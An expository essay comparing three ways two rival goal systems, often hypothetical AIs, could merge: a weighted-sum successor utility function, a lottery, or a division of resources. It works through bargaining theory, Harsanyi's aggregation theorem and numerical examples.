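# Why a Blended Utility Function Can Leave Every Rival System Worse Off Than a Lottery or a Split

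## Two goal systems and three ways to merge them

A goal system is an agent, human or artificial, together with the aims it pursues. Two goal systems with conflicting aims merge when they stop competing and put their resources under one agreement. States and companies often make partial mergers. Most of the writing on complete mergers concerns hypothetical AI systems, since a program could in principle hand everything it controls to a newly built program, called the *successor*, and then shut itself down.

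Two parties with different goals can merge them in at least three ways. They can build a successor that pursues a blend of both goals, hold a lottery to decide which goal to pursue, or divide the resources so that each party controls a share. "Let's go 60-40" could describe any of these, so people can easily switch between them without noticing, even though the resulting worlds can be very different.

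### Why rivals would look for a deal

Rivals have a reason to make a deal because fighting is costly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) modelled war as a costly lottery in which one side wins everything at issue with some probability and both sides pay for the fight. In his example, two players can split $100 in any way they agree on. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 on average. So neither player should accept less than $30, and any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. In general, if side A wins with probability *p*, and the fight costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B as fractions of the prize, then both prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Powell (2006) describes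 the prize as a pie that fighting makes smaller, so some division of the original pie would usually have given each side more than it has after the fight.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. First, both sides know there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Second, the prize is divisible. Third, both sides are risk-neutral or risk-averse, so neither prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to an even split.

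Conflicting estimates can still prevent the players from agreeing on a split. If both feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. Yet whatever the true odds are, some split would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon is less concerned about indivisible prizes, because states can pay each other or bring other issues into the bargain. Where a dispute has only two possible outcomes, they could in principle take turns or choose at random. He mentions Mafia families that apparently avoided internal wars by allotting construction contracts by lottery.

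The theory of war already includes the split and the lottery, but the blended utility function comes from work on machines.

### Dai's third AI and Alexander's handshake

Wei Dai (2008) began *trade or merge?*, a July message to the SL4 mailing list, with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but raise agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running an organisation have interests of their own. Human companies have to weigh these two sets of costs against each other.

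Dai thought that two AIs would find the choice much easier. By merging he meant that they create a third AI, which tries to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The third AI has no private interests to pull against its owners, so the agency costs do not go on for ever. The original AIs need only check, while they are building it, that it will in fact optimise the function they agreed on. Dai guessed that this would be much easier than proving what source code an already existing AI is running. (Whether it really is easy is a separate problem.)

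Dai concluded that, if this analysis is right, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a *singleton*, one agent in control of everything, which would maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions. AIs that cannot merge but can modify themselves might get the same benefit by each adopting a common combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai noted that this second route may stop short of a singleton, because once only two blocs with different utility functions remain, there is no third party left to verify the change.

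He kept the main idea in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he argued that AIs able to combine their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. He also argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't.

Scott Alexander gave the proposal its best-known form in his April 2018 essay *The Hour I First Believed*, where he called it a "values handshake". LessWrong, a discussion site, quotes the passage at length. In his example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. The two could fight when they meet, but each would risk being destroyed, and both would use resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks.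 The winner might be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might have a scorched-earth option, possibly even destroying the universe. If both can predict how the war would go, there is little point in fighting it.

The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI could sign a treaty that gives each half the universe. Alexander thought that superintelligences that trusted each other could do better. Suppose both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI 40%. Both then rewrite themselves as an agreed "child" superintelligence, which works to convert the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Alexander preferred this to the treaty partly because some resources may be better for paperclips and others for thumbtacks, and the child can put each to its best use without any trading. He also thought the child would present a united front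 to outsiders.

### The terms, in one small example

A simplified version of Alexander's story is enough to define the terms. Two machines, Clip and Tack, have found 100 tonnes of metal. A tonne makes either one crate of paperclips or one crate of thumbtacks. Clip cares only about how many crates of paperclips are made, and Tack only about how many crates of thumbtacks. If they fight, Clip wins with probability 0.6 and Tack with probability 0.4, and the fight ruins 20 tonnes whoever wins.

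A **utility function**, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's sense, assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher **expected utility**, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Clip's utility can simply be the number of crates of paperclips, and Tack's the number of crates of thumbtacks. Fighting then gives Clip an expected utility of 0.6 × 80 = 48 and Tack 0.4 × 80 = 32.

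That pair, (48, 32), is the **disagreement point**, what each party expects if they reach no agreement. Neither will accept a deal that offers it less.

The **feasible set** is every pair of expected utilities the two could get from their options. Here they can make any combination of crates that totals 100 or less, so the set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). The disagreement point lies inside the triangle because the fight wastes metal.

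An option is **Pareto-dominated** if some other available option is better for at least one party and worse for none. Fighting is dominated because both machines do better under a deal that yields (60, 40). They also both do better under any full use of the metal that gives Clip more than 48 crates and fewer than 68, which is Fearon's bargaining range. Nothing dominates (60, 40), since another crate for one machine means one fewer for the other. Pareto domination is a test for waste, so a grossly lopsided outcome like (100, 0), which uses all the metal, isn't dominated either.

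With these terms the three forms of merger are easy to state.

A **blend** is a successor with a single utility function made from the two old ones. In Dai's version, and in most later work, this function is a **weighted sum**, *w*1·*u*1 + *w*2·*u*2, where *u*1 and *u*2 are the parties' utility functions and the weights *w*1 and *w*2 are fixed in advance. Dai uses a weighted average, which is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2018 conference paper on one agent that serves several principals, takes the weighted sum from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi: if the principals agree about how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, then any policy that isn't Pareto-dominated maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

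A **lottery** is a random draw, at agreed odds, that decides which goal or outcome the successor pursues. One can judge it before the draw (*ex ante*) by expected utility, or after the draw (*ex post*) by what each party got.

In a **division**, or split, each goal system controls its own share of the resources and does as it likes with them.

### What "60-40" could mean

Alexander's wording supports each of the three ways to merge. He wrote that the child shares its parents' values in proportion to their strength, which sounds like weights in a utility function. The figures 60 and 40 began as odds of victory, so a lottery at those odds would give each side what it expected from a war, without the fighting. And a universe with a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks sounds like a division of matter. Clip and Tack can try out all three.

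| Arrangement | What happens to the metal | Clip expects | Tack expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | The fight ruins 20 tonnes and the winner uses the other 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Utility weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | All of it becomes paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| A draw at 60-40 odds | All of it becomes paperclips, or all of it thumbtacks | 60 | 40 |
| Shares of 60 and 40 tonnes | 60 crates of paperclips and 40 of thumbtacks | 60 | 40 |

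In the row for the utility weights, the successor maximises 0.6 × (paperclip crates) + 0.4 × (thumbtack crates). A tonne of metal earns it 0.6 as paperclips and 0.4 as thumbtacks, so it turns every tonne into paperclips. That scores 60, while a 60-40 assortment scores only 36 + 16 = 52. The weights set the rate at which the successor will exchange one good for the other, but they don't guarantee either system a share of the output. Tack would get no thumbtacks under this merger and could expect 32 crates from a war, so it would refuse to sign.

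The weights also mean nothing until someone fixes the units. Doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. Suppose Tack had counted half-crates instead of crates. The same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then give 0.6 for a tonne of paperclips and 0.8 for a tonne of thumbtacks, so the successor would make only thumbtacks. Odds in a draw and tonnes of metal don't depend on how either agent scales its utility.

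The draw and the shares give the same expected utilities here, but the draw gives everything to one machine, while the shares result in some of each product. Clip and Tack are indifferent between the two because each values its hundredth crate exactly as much as its first.

The blend can also do much better than a lottery or a split, as Alexander's remark about resources suggests. Suppose half the metal is steel, which yields a full crate of paperclips per tonne but only half a crate of thumbtacks, and the other half is brass, which has the opposite yields. Under weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor turns the steel into paperclips (0.6 against 0.2) and the brass into thumbtacks (0.4 against 0.3), making 50 crates of each. If the two machines instead split each metal 60-40 and never traded, Clip would make 45 crates and Tack 30. A lottery at 60-40 odds has the same expected result, so both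 machines prefer the blend. This advantage depends on the weights, though. At 0.7 and 0.3, the successor would use the brass for paperclips too, and Tack would again get nothing.

Two months after his first message, Dai found a counterexample to his own proposal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. An even division gives both AIs 0, and a 60-40 division gives one AI 1 and the other 0. The weighted sum also fails the weaker side, because a successor that counts both goals equally will pursue whichever has the higher chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with slightly worse prospects can foresee this and will not agree to merge. Dai thought it should agree only if the merger gave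 it close to a 50% chance, which a fair draw would do.

These AIs violate Fearon's assumption about risk. Each would rather gamble for the whole universe than accept half of it for certain, a preference Fearon considered implausible in a head of state (he allowed Hitler as a possible exception). A machine could have this preference, because its designers can give it whatever threshold they like. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory might be able to agree only on a successor that is not.

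A merger that one party refuses may still benefit the other. Tack rejects the weighted sum, but Clip, expecting 100 crates, would gladly accept it. Similarly, in the paperclip and staple case, the AI whose goal the successor adopts does better than it would from a fair draw. It is harder to say when *both* parties would reject the blend because some available lottery or division gives each of them more.

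## What maximising a weighted sum guarantees and what it does not

When a successor maximises a weighted sum of two parties' utilities, no lottery or division open to it would give both parties more utility than the option it chooses. This rules out only a loss shared by both parties, so the successor can still make one worse off to benefit the other.

### The guarantee

Suppose the successor maximises *w*1·*u*1 + *w*2·*u*2, with both weights above zero, and chooses plan X. Then X is not Pareto-dominated, which means that no available plan is better in expected utility for one party and at least as good for the other. If there were such a plan, it would have a higher weighted sum than X, because both weights are positive, and the successor would have chosen it instead.

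Y could be a division. If the successor can put 60 tonnes of metal into one project and 40 into another, it has already compared that division with everything else it could do.

Lotteries don't need to be on the successor's list, as long as their possible outcomes are. A lottery's weighted sum is an average of its outcomes' weighted sums, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Take Clip and Tack, with weights of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on thumbtacks. Turning all 100 tonnes into paperclips scores 60, and turning them all into thumbtacks scores 40. A draw at 60-40 odds scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, so the successor makes paperclips, although Tack would have preferred the draw and Clip would not.

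Both weights must be positive to rule out every kind of waste. Suppose the pile also contains ten tonnes of scrap that can only become thumbtacks, and Tack's weight is zero. The successor gains nothing by using the scrap, so it may leave it unused. That outcome is Pareto-dominated, because using the scrap would give Tack ten more crates without taking anything from Clip. But it isn't worse for both of them, because Clip does equally well either way.

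### From a good plan back to its weights

The parties cannot always reach every undominated plan by choosing suitable weights. Suppose there are only three plans, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to the two parties. None of them dominates another. If the weights add up to one, (4, 4) always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so the successor won't choose (4, 4) under any weights.

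If the parties can toss a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each expects 5, so the compromise worth (4, 4) is now dominated. That was the only plan that no weights could select, and the parties no longer have any reason to want it.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved the general result for two players who jointly build a machine to act for them. The players choose a *policy*, a complete rule for what the machine will do after any series of observations. Critch assumes that the machine can draw a random number before it observes anything, then follow one policy throughout with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*. A player's expected utility from this mixture is the average of their expected utilities from the two policies, weighted by the same probabilities.

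Under that assumption, Critch's Lemma 3 holds: a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are weights *w*1 and *w*2, neither of them negative and adding up to one, such that the policy maximises

*w*1 × (player 1's expected utility) + *w*2 × (player 2's expected utility).

The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point whose horizontal coordinate is player 1's expected utility and whose vertical coordinate is player 2's. Because the machine can mix any two policies, every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. The feasible set is therefore *convex*, meaning that its edge has no dents. One can draw a straight line through any point on the upper-right edge of a convex set so that the whole set lies on one side of the line. The slope of the line gives the weights, and a steeper line means more weight on player 1. In the example with three plans, (4, 4)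 sat in a dent between the other two points, and tossing a coin between those two plans filled the dent.

Critch uses a weak definition of "Pareto optimal", which only requires that no other policy would make *both* players better off. A policy that wastes the scrap meets this definition, so his lemma can allow a weight of zero. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for the stricter definition, which also rules out the waste. An outcome is Pareto optimal in the stricter sense exactly when it remains among the best options throughout some finite series of maximisations. The first step maximises a weighted sum, with zero weights allowed. Each later step maximises another weighted sum among the options that tied for the top in the step before, and the last sum has only positive weights. With the scrap, one could first maximise paperclips and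 then, among the plans that achieve this, maximise a sum that also counts thumbtacks, so that the scrap is made into thumbtacks.

*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) proves the same link between weights and good plans for policies that trade off profit against welfare. The proof requires the set of policies to be convex and compact. Compactness roughly means that the set includes its own edge, so that a best policy exists.

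### Harsanyi's theorem

Lemma 3 is about a single choice from a fixed menu, whereas John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem is about how an agent acting for a group should rank *all* prospects, including ones it may never face. Harsanyi had in mind a moral observer who judges what is good for society, and in a merger the successor takes the observer's place. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) states that if the individuals and the observer all have von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions, and a Pareto condition holds, then the observer's function is an affine function of the individuals' functions, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant.

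The Pareto condition connects the successor's ranking to those of the parties. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses a version in which a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

It may seem odd that such a mild condition should lead to addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both of them like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a coconut counts as 0 and a banana as 1. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

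| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Gamble 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, so she doesn't care which one they take. Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both, so he doesn't care either. By the Pareto condition, the two gambles are equally good overall.

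If the observer values two coconuts at 0, Gamble 1 is worth half the value of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Gamble 2 is worth half the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". The gambles are equally good, so giving both people their fruit must be worth as much as giving only Ann her apple plus giving only Bob his strawberry. A similar substitution shows that giving Ann an apple is worth her utility for apples times a fixed weight, and the same goes for Bob and strawberries, so the observer's value for giving both is a weighted sum of their utilities.

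Harsanyi used the theorem to argue for utilitarianism, a use that Amartya Sen and others objected to, as Mongin notes. One objection is that the numbers in the theorem represent preferences over gambles and might not measure anyone's well-being. This objection matters less for a merger, since the parties only want the successor to serve their preferences.

A merger depends more heavily on the premise that the successor must itself maximise expected utility. Some critics reject Independence, one of the axioms behind this premise. Under Independence, if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better. A successor would violate this axiom if it strictly preferred a fair draw between two goals to pursuing either goal for certain.

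*A fungibility theorem*, a post from January 2013, derives a weighted sum without that premise. It considers an agent with several values, such as personal welfare, family welfare and the survival of civilisation, who may have no consistent way to trade them off. If the agent can randomise among policies, any policy that is Pareto optimal for these values maximises some weighted sum of them. So an agent whose policy maximises no such sum could switch to one that does, and get more of at least one value without losing any of the others.

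### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee that no available lottery or division is better for both parties rests on five assumptions.

- The successor averages the parties' *utilities*. Building it around a new goal that lies somewhere between the two old goals is a different procedure.
- The blend is a plain weighted sum with positive weights. A blend that gives extra credit for balance doesn't fit the proof.
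- The parties agree about how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome. When they disagree, "expected utility" means something different to each of them, and Critch shows that a single weighted utility function is then generally not Pareto optimal.
- The menu is complete, so the successor can carry out any division that the parties could have arranged for themselves.
- The successor actually finds the maximum.

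A good plan can easily be left out of the available options by accident. In the earlier example, half the pile is steel, which is better for paperclips, and half is brass, which is better for thumbtacks. Clip and Tack can tell the metals apart, but suppose the successor's machinery can't. It mixes everything and gets an average of three-quarters of a crate from each tonne, whichever product it makes. With equal weights, every plan that uses the whole pile then scores the same, and the successor might make 37.5 crates of each product. If the machines had divided the pile instead, with the steel going to Clip and the brass to Tack, each would have made 50 crates. Merging leaves them both worse off, even though the successor maximised their weighted sum over the plans it had.

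If a plan scores slightly below the maximum, no other plan can make both parties much better off. Suppose the weights add up to one and the successor's plan scores 2 points below the best available. No other plan could then give each party more than 2 extra units, because that would raise the score by more than 2.

Small errors in the blend are also tolerable, because a successor that never departs from unanimity by more than a small amount still has a utility function close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a decision-maker whose utility for one option is at most a small amount *ε* lower than for another whenever everyone in a group finds the first at least as good. Nascimento proves that this decision-maker's utility function is within *ε*/2 of some weighted sum at every option.

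### Why one side can still refuse

An arrangement can meet all five assumptions and still be unacceptable to one party. In Dai's example, a paperclip AI and a staple AI each need 60% of the universe to score 1. The table shows what each AI can expect if the successor is certain to achieve whichever goal it pursues.

| Arrangement | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Equally weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
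| Equal division of the universe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, if paperclips win | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, if staples win | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the equal division is worse for both AIs than another listed option, because both would do better with the coin. The weighted sum is not dominated, because if paperclips win, nothing can help the staple AI without lowering the paperclip AI's score below 1.

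The staple AI would still refuse to sign. Suppose that if the two AIs fight, each has a 0.4 chance of reaching its goal, and there is a 0.2 chance that the war ruins both. The disagreement point is then (0.4, 0.4). By signing, the staple AI would give up a 40% chance of success and get nothing in return. The coin flip gives each AI a 0.5 chance, so both would agree to it.

In the table, a successor with equal weights is indifferent between tossing the coin and pursuing either goal. That changes if one goal is even slightly more likely to succeed. If the successor has a 95% chance of success with paperclips and a 94% chance with staples, pursuing paperclips scores 0.95 and tossing the coin scores 0.945, so it pursues paperclips. Compared with the coin, this raises the total by only 0.005 but cuts the staple AI's chance of success from 47% to zero.

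Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The two goals tie at one exact ratio, and on either side of it the successor strictly prefers one of them. Dai therefore thought the two AIs might need a successor that violates standard decision theory, in which a random mixture of two outcomes can't be better than both of them.

His argument depends on the AIs knowing these probabilities before they merge. Suppose they merge earlier, when each goal is equally likely to turn out to be the easier one. Each AI then expects the successor to adopt its goal half the time, and only when that goal has the better prospects. That is slightly better for both of them than a fair coin toss, so neither has a reason to refuse, even though the same weighted sum can be a terrible deal once the facts are known.

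### Why small changes in the weights can move everything

The 60% threshold is unusual, but the same thing happens with ordinary linear preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob are sharing 100 slices of cake, and each slice is worth one unit of utility to whoever gets it. If Ann's weight is 0.501 and Bob's is 0.499, giving Ann the whole cake scores 50.1 and an even split scores 50, so Ann gets everything. Swapping the weights would give Bob everything. If the weights are equal, every way of sharing the cake scores 50, and the successor has no reason to choose one over another. Even then, if slices were slightly cheaper to deliver to Ann, she would get the whole cake.

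The cause is the shape of the *Pareto frontier*, the upper-right edge of the feasible set. Here it is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). Maximising a weighted sum along such a line leads to one end or the other, unless the weights match its slope, in which case every point ties.

The split instead changes gradually with the weights if each extra slice is worth less than the one before. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the number of slices they get. The frontier is now curved, and the successor gives Ann a fraction *w*1² / (*w*1² + *w*2²) of the cake. With weights of 0.501 and 0.499, she gets 50.2 slices.

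Even here, the weights do not equal the shares each person gets. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Ann 69 slices and Bob 31. To get a 60-40 split, they would have to work backwards from it to find the weights.

The square roots in this example come from Ann and Bob's own preferences, and the successor just adds up their utilities. If their preferences were linear, no choice of weights would single out a 60-40 split, so Ann and Bob would have to specify the split separately or draw lots to decide which weights to install.

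### Choosing weights by a formula

Because the weights matter so much, the parties need a way to choose them. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* distinguishes two approaches. An *individual* normalisation rescales each party's utility function without using the other party's, then adds the results. A *collective* normalisation lets the scale for one party depend on the other party's utilities as well.

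Range normalisation, the simplest individual method, assigns 0 to each party's worst option and 1 to its best. This removes the arbitrary units that let Tack gain weight by counting in half-crates, but it makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Adding a plan that would be disastrous for Ann lengthens her range, so all the differences between the remaining plans count for less on her scale. The method also rewards exaggeration, since a party can make a compromise less likely by reporting its second-best option as worthless.

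Variance normalisation instead gives all the utility functions the same spread across the options. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, discusses an argument for it by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. They show that, on fairly strong assumptions of ignorance, it gives every participant equal voting power, meaning each is equally likely to change which option wins.

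Treutlein, who studies how distant agents with different values could cooperate without any contact, rejects the method for his purposes. He argues that a compromise must leave every participant better off than no compromise, because otherwise rational agents won't take part. In his example, two players face four possible outcomes, worth (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), and they get (0, 0) if they don't cooperate. Both players' utilities have the same variance across the four outcomes, so normalising doesn't change the ranking and the raw numbers can be added directly. The totals are 0, −4, 2 and −2, so the method selects (−1, 3), which leaves player 1 worse off than without cooperation.

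The arithmetic is right, but the example is weaker than it looks because Player 1 already gets its best possible outcome without cooperating, so no deal could have attracted it. In a more convincing example, both players could gain from a deal, but maximising the normalised sum would still lead to an outcome that one of them would reject.

Another example from Treutlein's report can provide such a case. One player has 10 units of a resource and the other has 5, and each can spend its units on either player's goal. Player 1 gets one unit of utility for each unit anyone spends on its goal. Player 2 has diminishing returns. It gets √(2*r*) units of utility when a player spends *r* units on its goal, and the utilities from the two players' spending are added together. If they don't cooperate, each spends everything on its own goal.

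The table shows the results of three rules for choosing a compromise. The right-hand column shows the results if the players first swap resources, so that player 2 has the 10 units and player 1 has the 5.

| Rule | Player 1 has 10 units, player 2 has 5 | Player 1 has 5 units, player 2 has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | (10, 3.16) | (5, 4.47) |
| Sum with equal weights | (14, 2) | (14, 2) |
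| Sum after range normalisation | (11.1, 3.93) | (11.1, 3.93) |
| Nash bargaining | (11.3, 3.84) | (7.6, 5.4) |

With equal weights, player 2 does worse than it would alone, whoever has the larger stock. Range normalisation benefits both players in the middle column, but it gives the same answer after the swap, when player 2 could get 4.47 alone and so would have no reason to accept 3.93. In the last row, both players still get more than they would alone after the swap, so a good deal is available.

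The normalised sum can't adjust to the swap because its formula uses only the utility functions and the list of possible outcomes, and the swap changes only the disagreement point.

### Choosing weights by bargaining

Bargaining rules start from the disagreement point. Among outcomes that leave no party below that point, the *Nash bargaining solution* (last row of the table) is the one that maximises the *product* of the parties' gains. A product is small if either gain is close to zero, so the rule avoids one-sided deals. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Both rules produce Pareto-optimal outcomes, so by Lemma 3 some set of weights would lead a successor to the same outcome. For the Nash outcome in the middle column, those weights are about 0.34 for player 1 and 0.66 for player 2.

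On a flat frontier, weights alone do not specify the division the parties agreed on. Clip and Tack expect 48 and 32 crates if they fight, and they have 100 to share. The Nash solution gives them 58 and 42. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 56.7 and 43.3 if each machine's best possible outcome is measured over everything feasible, as Treutlein does. Both divisions lie on the same straight line, and only equal weights make either one a maximum. A successor with equal weights would rate making 100 crates of paperclips equally highly, so the machines would need to write the agreed numbers into its instructions as well as the weights.

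Bargaining also makes the weights depend on which options are on offer. Two commenters on *A fungibility theorem* discussed this using the example of two people buying a raffle ticket together. Ticket B is worth 0.66 to the first buyer and 1.24 to the second, and ticket C is worth 0.64 and 1.86. If they don't buy a ticket, they get 0.635 and 1. Adding up the utilities favours C, by 2.50 to 1.90. But the first buyer hardly cares whether they buy a ticket, which is a strong bargaining position. The product of the gains is 0.025 × 0.24 = 0.0060 for B and 0.005 × 0.86 = 0.0043 for C, so if they have to choose one ticket outright, the Nash rule picks B. A weighted sum would pick B only if the first buyer had more than 31 times the weight of the second.

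Now suppose a new ticket goes on sale, offering a good chance of an ibis, which the first buyer badly wants. That buyer is no longer indifferent to making a deal, and so loses the advantage. This changes the bargain, so the old weights no longer match it.

One commenter took this as an objection to the whole approach. If the parties have to bargain before they can calculate the weights, they have already made the decision, and a machine that maximises the resulting sum only repeats their work. They could just as well build a machine that applies the bargaining rule directly. Another participant suggested that the parties could choose once for all the menus they might face. If they have a probability for each menu, a complete policy for all of them is itself a single option, and a Pareto-optimal policy of this kind maximises one fixed weighted sum. The first commenter accepted this but pointed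 out that different probabilities would lead to different weights, so no single sum reproduces the bargaining rule in general.

A single bargain that covers everything has a practical advantage over separate bargains. Treutlein proves that using different weights in different places is never Pareto optimal when the players act in separate places, their utilities add up across those places, and the frontiers are smooth. Suppose Clip and Tack bargain separately over two mines. At the northern mine, where Clip is in the stronger position, the successor refuses to give up one crate of paperclips to make two more crates of thumbtacks. At the southern mine, where Tack is in the stronger position, the successor refuses to give up one crate of thumbtacks to make two more crates of paperclips. Making both exchanges would produce one more crate of paperclips for Clip and one more crate of thumbtacks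 for Tack. Each mine uses its metal efficiently on its own, but the two bargains together leave both machines worse off than they could be under a single set of weights.

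## Averaging the goals instead of the utilities

Suppose one AI wants to make as many red paperclips as possible and another wants to make as many blue ones. Two suggestions for a values handshake are that they make purple paperclips together and that they fill 70% of the universe with red paperclips and 30% with blue. Of these compromises, the purple one could leave each AI with nothing it values.

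Two AIs, Red and Blue, have 100 tonnes of metal, and each tonne makes one crate of paperclips. If each AI's utility is the number of crates in its own color, a purple crate adds nothing to either utility. Turning all the metal into purple paperclips gives Red and Blue utilities of (0, 0), the same as throwing it away. Tossing a fair coin for all the metal gives expected utilities of (50, 50), and a 70-30 split gives (70, 30). Even a war that ruined 20 tonnes, and that each AI was equally likely to win, would give each an expected utility of 40.

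With other utility functions, purple would be a better deal. Suppose Red counts units of red dye, Blue counts units of blue dye, and each crate takes one unit, which for purple is half red and half blue. Purple then gives (50, 50), the same as the coin flip. Or suppose each AI values a purple crate at 0.7 of a crate in its own colour. Purple then gives (70, 70), and no lottery or split between red and blue could give both of them that much.

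The purple deal averages the *goals* by setting a new target between the two old ones, while Dai's merger averages the *utilities*. The guarantee that a weighted sum is never worse for both parties applies only to Dai's merger.

### The midpoint against a coin

Two astronomers share a telescope that can point in only one direction all night. One wants to photograph a star at position 0, and the other a star at position 1. A photograph is worth 1 if the star is in the centre, less if it is off to the side, and nothing if the telescope points a quarter of the way or more towards the other star. If they compromise and point the telescope halfway between the stars, they photograph neither, so their utilities are (0, 0). If they toss a fair coin, each has an even chance of a perfect photograph, so their expected utilities are (0.5, 0.5).

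Now suppose two people share an office, and one likes it at 18°C and the other at 24°C. If these temperatures are 0 and 1 on the same kind of line, and each person's discomfort is the square of the distance from their favourite temperature, then each loses 0.5² = 0.25 at 21°C. If they toss a coin for the thermostat, each has an even chance of losing 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, so both prefer the compromise.

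The two cases have the same targets and the same midpoint, so the difference comes entirely from how quickly utility falls with distance.

| How utility falls with distance from the target | Each party at the midpoint | Each party with a fair coin | Better for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| To zero, a quarter of the way along | 0 | 0.5 | Coin |
| By the square root of the distance | −0.71 | −0.5 | Coin |
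| By the distance | −0.5 | −0.5 | Tie |
| By the square of the distance | −0.25 | −0.5 | Midpoint |

In general, a party prefers a middle outcome *m* to a fair coin between *a* and *b* exactly when

*u*(*m*) > ½*u*(*a*) + ½*u*(*b*).

A party prefers the middle outcome *m* to a coin flip between *a* and *b* if its utility curve at *m* lies above the straight line joining the curve's points at *a* and *b*. *Strategic Ambiguity with Probabilistic Voting* (Asako, 2019) uses a simple version in which each person's favourite option is worth 1 and their least favourite is worth 0, so the middle option beats the coin flip if it is worth more than ½.

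Even if one party rejects a fair coin toss, both might prefer some other lottery to the middle. Suppose the middle is worth 0.7 to the first party and 0.1 to the second. The first party prefers the middle to a fair coin toss, which is worth only 0.5. But a lottery that gives the first party's favourite an 80% chance of winning is worth 0.8 to the first party and 0.2 to the second, so both prefer it to the middle.

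In *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (1969), the economist Richard Zeckhauser worked out when such a lottery exists. Each person's favourite is worth 100 to them and their least favourite 0. Some lottery over the two extremes is better for both people than the middle if their utilities for the middle add up to less than 100, but not if they add up to more. In one of his examples, the middle is worth 70 to one person and 60 to the other. The first person needs at least a 70% chance of winning to give up the middle, and the second needs at least 60%, so no lottery can satisfy both. In another example, the middle is worth 40 to the first person and 20 to the second, so any lottery that gives the first person between a 40% and an 80% chance is better for both.

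### Why the two kinds of averaging look alike

With squared losses, averaging the goals and averaging the utilities lead to the same choice. Let *x* be the temperature on the line from 0 to 1. The average of the two people's losses is

½*x*² + ½(1 − *x*)² = (*x* − ½)² + ¼.

The first term on the right is the squared loss of someone whose favourite temperature is the midpoint. The ¼ is the same for every temperature, so it doesn't affect which one is best. A successor that maximises the average of the two utilities therefore acts as if it had a single target at ½.

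This also works with unequal weights. If the weights add up to one and the targets are *a* and *b*, then

*w*1(*x* − *a*)² + *w*2(*x* − *b*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + *w*1*w*2(*a* − *b*)², where *m* = *w*1*a* + *w*2*b*.

Under squared error, with weights of 0.6 on the target at 0 and 0.4 on the target at 1, the successor aims for 0.4, so "60-40" does mean a point 40% of the way along. Squared error is so common in statistics and engineering that people can easily come to treat averaging goals and averaging utilities as the same procedure.

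With other losses, averaging the goals and averaging the utilities give different results. If each person's loss is the distance from their target, every temperature between 0 and 1 has the same average loss of ½, so a successor with equal weights has no reason to prefer the midpoint. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it chooses 0, while the averaged goal is still 0.4. For the astronomers, the average of the utilities is 0.5 at either star and zero everywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and the averaged goal is in the middle of that range.

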